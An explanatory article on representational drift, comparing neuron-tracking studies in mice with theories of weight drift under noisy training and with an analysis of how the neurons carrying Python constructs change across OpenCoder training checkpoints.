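Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, recorded drift in five mice. The mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze whose walls were black or white at the start. To get a reward, they had to turn right after black walls and left after white ones. Once the mice did this almost perfectly, the researchers imaged neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, a region that helps link what an animal sees to what it does. They tracked the same neurons for about a month, with only occasional days off.

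On any one day, about 29% of the active neurons distinguished the two kinds of trial, but only about 2% of neurons did so on every day the researchers could identify them. In most of the changes, a neuron began to distinguish the trials or stopped doing so. Retuning in the strict sense, where a neuron switches from clearly preferring one kind of trial to clearly preferring the other, was rare. It occurred in 4.7% of neurons, compared with 1.4% between two sets of trials from a single day and 45–50% when the neurons' identities were shuffled between days.

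The population as a whole changed much less. It contained about as much information about the trial each day, and a decoder trained on one day's activity still did better than chance more than a week later. The mice also needed this region for the task. Suppressing activity there in other mice lowered accuracy from about 85% to just above chance.

Some apparent drift in animals comes from changes in behaviour. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* (2022) points out that arousal and running affect neurons in many brain regions, including ones that have little to do with the stimulus. Driscoll and colleagues checked for this by comparing trials in which the mice ran in similar and dissimilar ways, and found that the difference in activity was small compared with the change over weeks. In artificial networks, researchers can avoid the problem by giving every checkpoint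 the same inputs.

### How weights can move without changing the output

A network can drift if several settings of its weights give the same output. Suppose two neurons receive the same input *x* and multiply it by the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, and the network adds their activations. If the correct output is *x*, any weights that satisfy *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1 will produce it. Training might end at (0.9, 0.1), with neuron 1 supplying most of the output. If noise later moves the weights to (0.1, 0.9), the output is the same, but neuron 2 now supplies most of it. Removing neuron 1 would reduce the output by 90% at the first checkpoint but by only 10% at the second.

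Suppose that each training step also adds a separate random number, typically about 0.01 in size, to each weight. The gradient lowers both weights when their sum is above 1 and raises both when it is below 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and inputs of size 1, the sum typically stays within about 0.02 of its target. But nothing corrects the difference between the weights. The typical change in this difference grows with the square root of the number of steps and reaches 1.6 after about 13,000 steps, enough to move the weights from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9).

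If *w*₁ and *w*₂ were the neurons' outgoing weights instead, the swap would change the neurons' roles but not their activations, so recordings of their responses wouldn't show it.

In a network with several layers, later layers have to adjust when earlier ones drift. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (2024) demonstrates this with a trained network whose hidden weights keep changing. The network still performed well while its output weights were being trained, but it performed much worse when the output weights were frozen and the hidden weights drifted at random.

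The two-weight example does not explain where the noise comes from. Every training example pushes both weights by the same amount, so only the added random numbers change the difference between them.

### Noise from the training examples

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, worked out how ordinary training can supply the noise. They studied a network without non-linear functions that learns to reproduce its input **x**, a list of *n* numbers. It has incoming weights *U* and outgoing weights *W*, and its loss on one example is

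$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mathbf{x}-WU\mathbf{x}\rVert^2+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\left(\lVert W\rVert^2+\lVert U\rVert^2\right)$$

The first part is the error, and the second is a penalty on large weights, whose strength is γ. If we rotate all the hidden activations and adjust the outgoing weights to match, the loss stays the same. The best solutions therefore form a continuous surface instead of a single point. Drift along this surface arises in four steps:

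1. The penalty keeps the weights slightly too small to reproduce the input exactly. Error and penalty balance on average but not on each example, so every example pushes the weights a little way off the surface.
2. The average gradient pulls them back. Their typical squared distance from the surface stays small and is proportional to the learning rate η.
3. Away from the surface, an example's gradient also has a small component along it, which grows with the distance.
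4. Nothing reverses the movement along the surface, so these small steps add up to a random walk that turns the hidden representations.

If the inputs are random and equally common in every direction, the rate of drift is

$$D=\frac{\eta^3\gamma^4(n-1)(n+2)}{16(1-\gamma)}$$

where *D* is half the average squared angle, in radians, by which the representation of an input turns in one training step. Two of the three factors of η come from squaring the size of the update, and the third comes from the squared distance in step 2. Halving the learning rate therefore makes drift eight times slower per step. Without the penalty there is no drift, because the network reproduces every input exactly and no example produces a gradient.

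The formula also shows how slow this kind of drift can be. With ten inputs, a learning rate of 0.005 and a penalty of 0.04 (settings used in the paper's simulations), a representation typically turns by only about 0.1 degrees in a million steps. With 1,000 inputs and the other settings unchanged, it turns by about 12 degrees, because it can drift in many more directions.

The theory also predicts that representations of frequent inputs drift more slowly, since training keeps correcting them. This prediction was meant to explain a result from the mouse olfactory cortex. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020) followed 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days. Responses to the same smells agreed closely across trials within a day (R² = 0.94), but hardly at all after 32 days (R² = 0.08). In a further experiment, representations of smells the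 mice met every day rotated by 0.4 degrees a day, compared with 0.9 degrees for unfamiliar smells. When the daily exposure stopped, both drifted at about 1 degree a day.

In the two-layer model, an input that makes up half of all examples drifts about 54% more slowly than the others, close to the difference in the mice. But the model's drift is a rigid rotation, which keeps the angles between representations the same apart from small fluctuations, whereas in the mice the similarities between the representations of smells also changed. Experience doesn't slow drift everywhere in the brain. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* (2024) cites studies in which it made place cells, neurons that respond to an animal's location, less stable.

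### When drift has a direction

If drift were a pure random walk among equally good solutions, a neuron might change what it responds to, but the average selectivity and the number of active neurons should stay about the same. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, found that drift can change both. They trained a network with one hidden layer to predict what a simulated animal would see next as it moved along a corridor, and added random noise to every weight update. The loss soon stopped falling, but they continued training for much longer. Over this period performance hardly changed, but more and more hidden units stopped responding to any input, and the remaining ones became more informative about the animal's position.

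Ratzon and colleagues explain this with a simple loss, (*xy*)², which is zero wherever *y* = 0. Suppose *x* is 3 and noise moves *y* from 0 to 0.1. The gradient is then 1.8 for *y* and 0.06 for *x*, so the next step mostly moves *y* back towards zero but also reduces *x* slightly. If noise moves *y* to −0.1 instead, the gradient for *y* changes sign but the gradient for *x* doesn't, so *x* decreases again. A smaller *x* makes the loss rise less steeply around *y* = 0, so noise moves the weights towards flatter regions, where further noise increases the loss less. This is the implicit regularisation in the paper's title, a preference for certain solutions without an explicit term for it in the loss.

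In their network, silent units make the loss flatter, because small changes to the weights of a unit well below its activation threshold don't affect the output. The researchers ran 1,151 simulations with different tasks, learning rules and types of noise, and almost all showed fast learning followed by slow movement in a particular direction. Networks trained by gradient descent without noise stopped changing once they had learned the task. But Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, made activity sparser even without added noise.

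Ratzon and colleagues divide training into three overlapping phases. The network first learns the task, then its activity slowly becomes sparser, and finally individual units keep changing while the overall statistics stay constant. They found signs of the second phase in four sets of recordings from the hippocampus of mice and rats, where the number of active cells fell over time but the active ones carried more information about location. In a fifth set, from mice that had known the environment for six to nine days, both measures were stable, as expected in the third phase.

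The kind of noise also affects the drift. *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* (2022) compared several kinds in convolutional networks. Of these, node dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, best reproduced the drift in the mouse visual cortex.

OpenCoder somewhat resembles the second phase, because its raw responses to most constructs shrank long after the loss had levelled off. But its carrier sets also spread over more neurons, and Wilam doesn't report how many neurons fell silent. OpenCoder's gated neurons have no threshold below which they output exactly zero, so the link between silence and flatness may not apply to them.

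### Five explanations for OpenCoder

Wilam considers five explanations for why the carriers of Python constructs keep changing:

| Explanation | What keeps the neurons changing | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Free diffusion | Noise moves the weights in directions that don't affect the loss | Steady change at a constant learning rate, slower for common constructs |
| Displacement | New learning takes over neurons | More turnover where other constructs gain neurons |
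| Branching | Neurons move on to related constructs | Neurons that leave a set respond more to related constructs |
| Equivalent implementations | Many sets of neurons can do the same job, and training moves among them | The construct stays readable, and neurons return |
| Weight decay | Training shrinks all the weights slightly at every step | Weights move even where the gradient is zero |

At some positions, the model had almost nothing left to learn. After `for x`, where the code can continue in more than one way, its loss was 0.55 to 0.59 nats, close to the 0.571 nats of unpredictability in the prompts themselves. But individual examples can still change the weights even where the average loss is flat, so there is still plenty of noise in the weight updates.

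#### Free diffusion

Before looking at the data, Wilam had adopted both of Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's predictions, but the one about frequency failed. The theory predicts a positive correlation between how common a construct is and the share of its carriers that stay. Wilam found a median correlation of −0.07 across 19 early checkpoints and −0.03 late in training. A pilot with 30 constructs had given +0.54, but this didn't hold in the full set of 162 constructs with known frequencies.

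Wilam considers the prediction refuted. That conclusion is fair for a strong effect, but the two-layer model predicts only a weak one unless an input is very common. An input that makes up 10% of the examples drifts about 12% more slowly than the others, and one that makes up 1% drifts about 1% more slowly. A language model's inputs have a very different structure, so these numbers don't carry over directly, but Wilam's test could easily have missed an effect this small on Python constructs.

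The weights provide a more direct test. OpenCoder trained at a constant learning rate of 0.0003 after a short warm-up. With an optimiser of the Adam type, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, however large the gradient is. If successive steps were independent, the typical movement after *D* steps would be

$$\eta\sqrt{D}$$

A free random walk of 1,000 steps would cover a distance of 0.0095, compared with 0.3 if every step went in the same direction. Wilam found that the three weight matrices of the MLP block in layer 12 moved 51–67% as far as a free random walk would. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the figure was 65% early in training and 30% late. The steps therefore partly cancelled each other out, and more so later in training. Wilam describes this as a random walk confined to a region that gradually shrinks.

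OpenCoder's developers haven't published which optimiser they used, so the percentages depend on the assumption that it was of the Adam type. The fall from 65% to 30% is more reliable, because the same assumption applies to both numbers. But the measurements cover only one of 24 layers.

The slowdown in turnover is weaker evidence against free diffusion than it seems. The overall size of the weights in the three matrices grew by 81–89% during the recorded training. When a neuron's weight vector becomes nearly twice as long, a change of the same size turns it only about half as far. What a neuron responds to most strongly depends largely on the vector's direction, so even a free random walk would change this more slowly as the weights grew. The weights also moved less over time, which is better evidence against free diffusion because their growth can't explain it in the same way.

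The weights of carriers (neurons that respond to a construct) moved as far as those of randomly chosen neurons in the same layer, to within 1.4%. Whatever drives the movement therefore seems to affect the whole layer, not just the carriers.

#### Displacement and branching

Displacement would mean that the model reassigns neurons from old things to new ones. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) describes a similar proposal for the brain, in which storing new memories gradually overwrites the connections behind old activity patterns. When two of the mice in Driscoll and colleagues' study learned additional wall patterns, activity changed slightly more within a session, but the rate of change across days was about the same.

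The evidence for displacement in OpenCoder is also weak. Constructs had slightly higher turnover when other constructs' carrier sets grew more, but the correlation was only 0.09. Turnover did not follow how quickly a layer's neurons came into use. Neurons that belonged to many carrier sets changed their memberships least, although competition should affect them most. This last result could have a simple alternative explanation, because a neuron in many sets may respond strongly to Python code in general, which would keep it well above the cut-off.

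The test also used only Python prompts, which cover part of what the model was learning. Neurons could have left the set for `for` because the model started using them for another programming language, and the test would not have detected this.

The slow separation of the constructs' carrier sets does not have to come from new learning either. *Stability through plasticity* (2025) models drift as random movement that leaves a network's output unchanged, and finds that this drift alone can make representations less similar, an effect researchers have often attributed to learning. The result fits Wilam's finding that the separation was unrelated to how much the model improved on the rarer construct.

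Wilam's test found no support for branching, but it covered only neurons that left a carrier set. This limitation matters less here than it did for the question of whether neurons spread to related meanings, because a neuron that adds a meaning while staying in its old set doesn't contribute to that set's turnover. It could still push another neuron out of the set it joins, and the test would not detect this.

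#### Equivalent implementations

Wilam considers equivalent implementations the best supported of the five explanations. The model kept handling the constructs correctly while the neurons carrying them changed, and many neurons returned to sets they had left. In the two-weight example, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are equivalent in the same sense.

This explains why the neurons *can* change without harming the model, but not what makes them change. The two-weight network has infinitely many equivalent solutions, yet without noise it would stay at the first one it reached. The explanation is also hard to refute with this record, since almost any case of stable behaviour with changing neurons would fit it. Wilam therefore combines it with the first explanation, so that noise causes the changes and the need to keep the output correct limits them. Neither part explains why these limits tighten while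 the learning rate stays the same.

#### Weight decay

Weight decay multiplies each weight by a number slightly below 1 at every step, so it can change neurons that receive no other signal. OpenCoder's developers haven't published their decay setting, but Wilam calculates that the usual default would account for only a small fraction of the measured movement. The weights also grew, whereas decay shrinks them, so decay is unlikely to be the main cause.

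Weight decay could still contribute indirectly. In Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's model, the penalty on large weights, which works much like weight decay, is essential for drift even when it is small, because without it individual examples would stop producing gradients. A language model probably doesn't need weight decay to keep producing gradients, since text is never fully predictable and almost every example leaves some error.

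### A lower learning rate and new data

The theory also predicts that drift slows when the learning rate falls. OpenCoder's annealing branch seems to confirm this. Over the same number of steps, the carrier sets of all 169 constructs changed more slowly there than in the main run.

However, the training data mixture changed just as the learning rate began to fall. If the new data were more uniform, for example, successive batches would push the weights in more similar directions, which could reduce the noise even at the old learning rate. The branch is also short, and turnover had already been slowing in the main run, where the learning rate was constant. Behaviour hadn't fully settled on the branch either, since seven of the 23 loss curves that Wilam could compare with the main run ended clearly lower.

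Even if the data had stayed the same, a slowdown would not have shown which explanation is right, because smaller training steps reduce both random movement and the speed at which new learning can displace the neurons that previously carried a function.

Wilam proposes training one model twice on the same text, once with a constant learning rate and once with a decaying one, and saving checkpoints early enough to record how the carriers form. Both runs should also start from the same weights and process the text in the same order, so that any difference between them would come from the learning rate.

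This experiment could separate noise from new learning if the run with the decaying learning rate improves faster, as models often do when the rate falls. That run would then be learning more while taking smaller steps. The carriers should change more in that run than in the other if new learning displaces them, and less if noise moves them. If both runs improved equally fast, lower turnover in the run with smaller steps would fit either explanation.

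A researcher could also vary the batch size while keeping the learning rate and number of steps the same. Larger batches average over more examples, which reduces the noise in each step. They also expose the model to more text, so the researcher would have to compare checkpoints with similar losses. If the carriers still changed more slowly with larger batches, noise would be the more likely cause.
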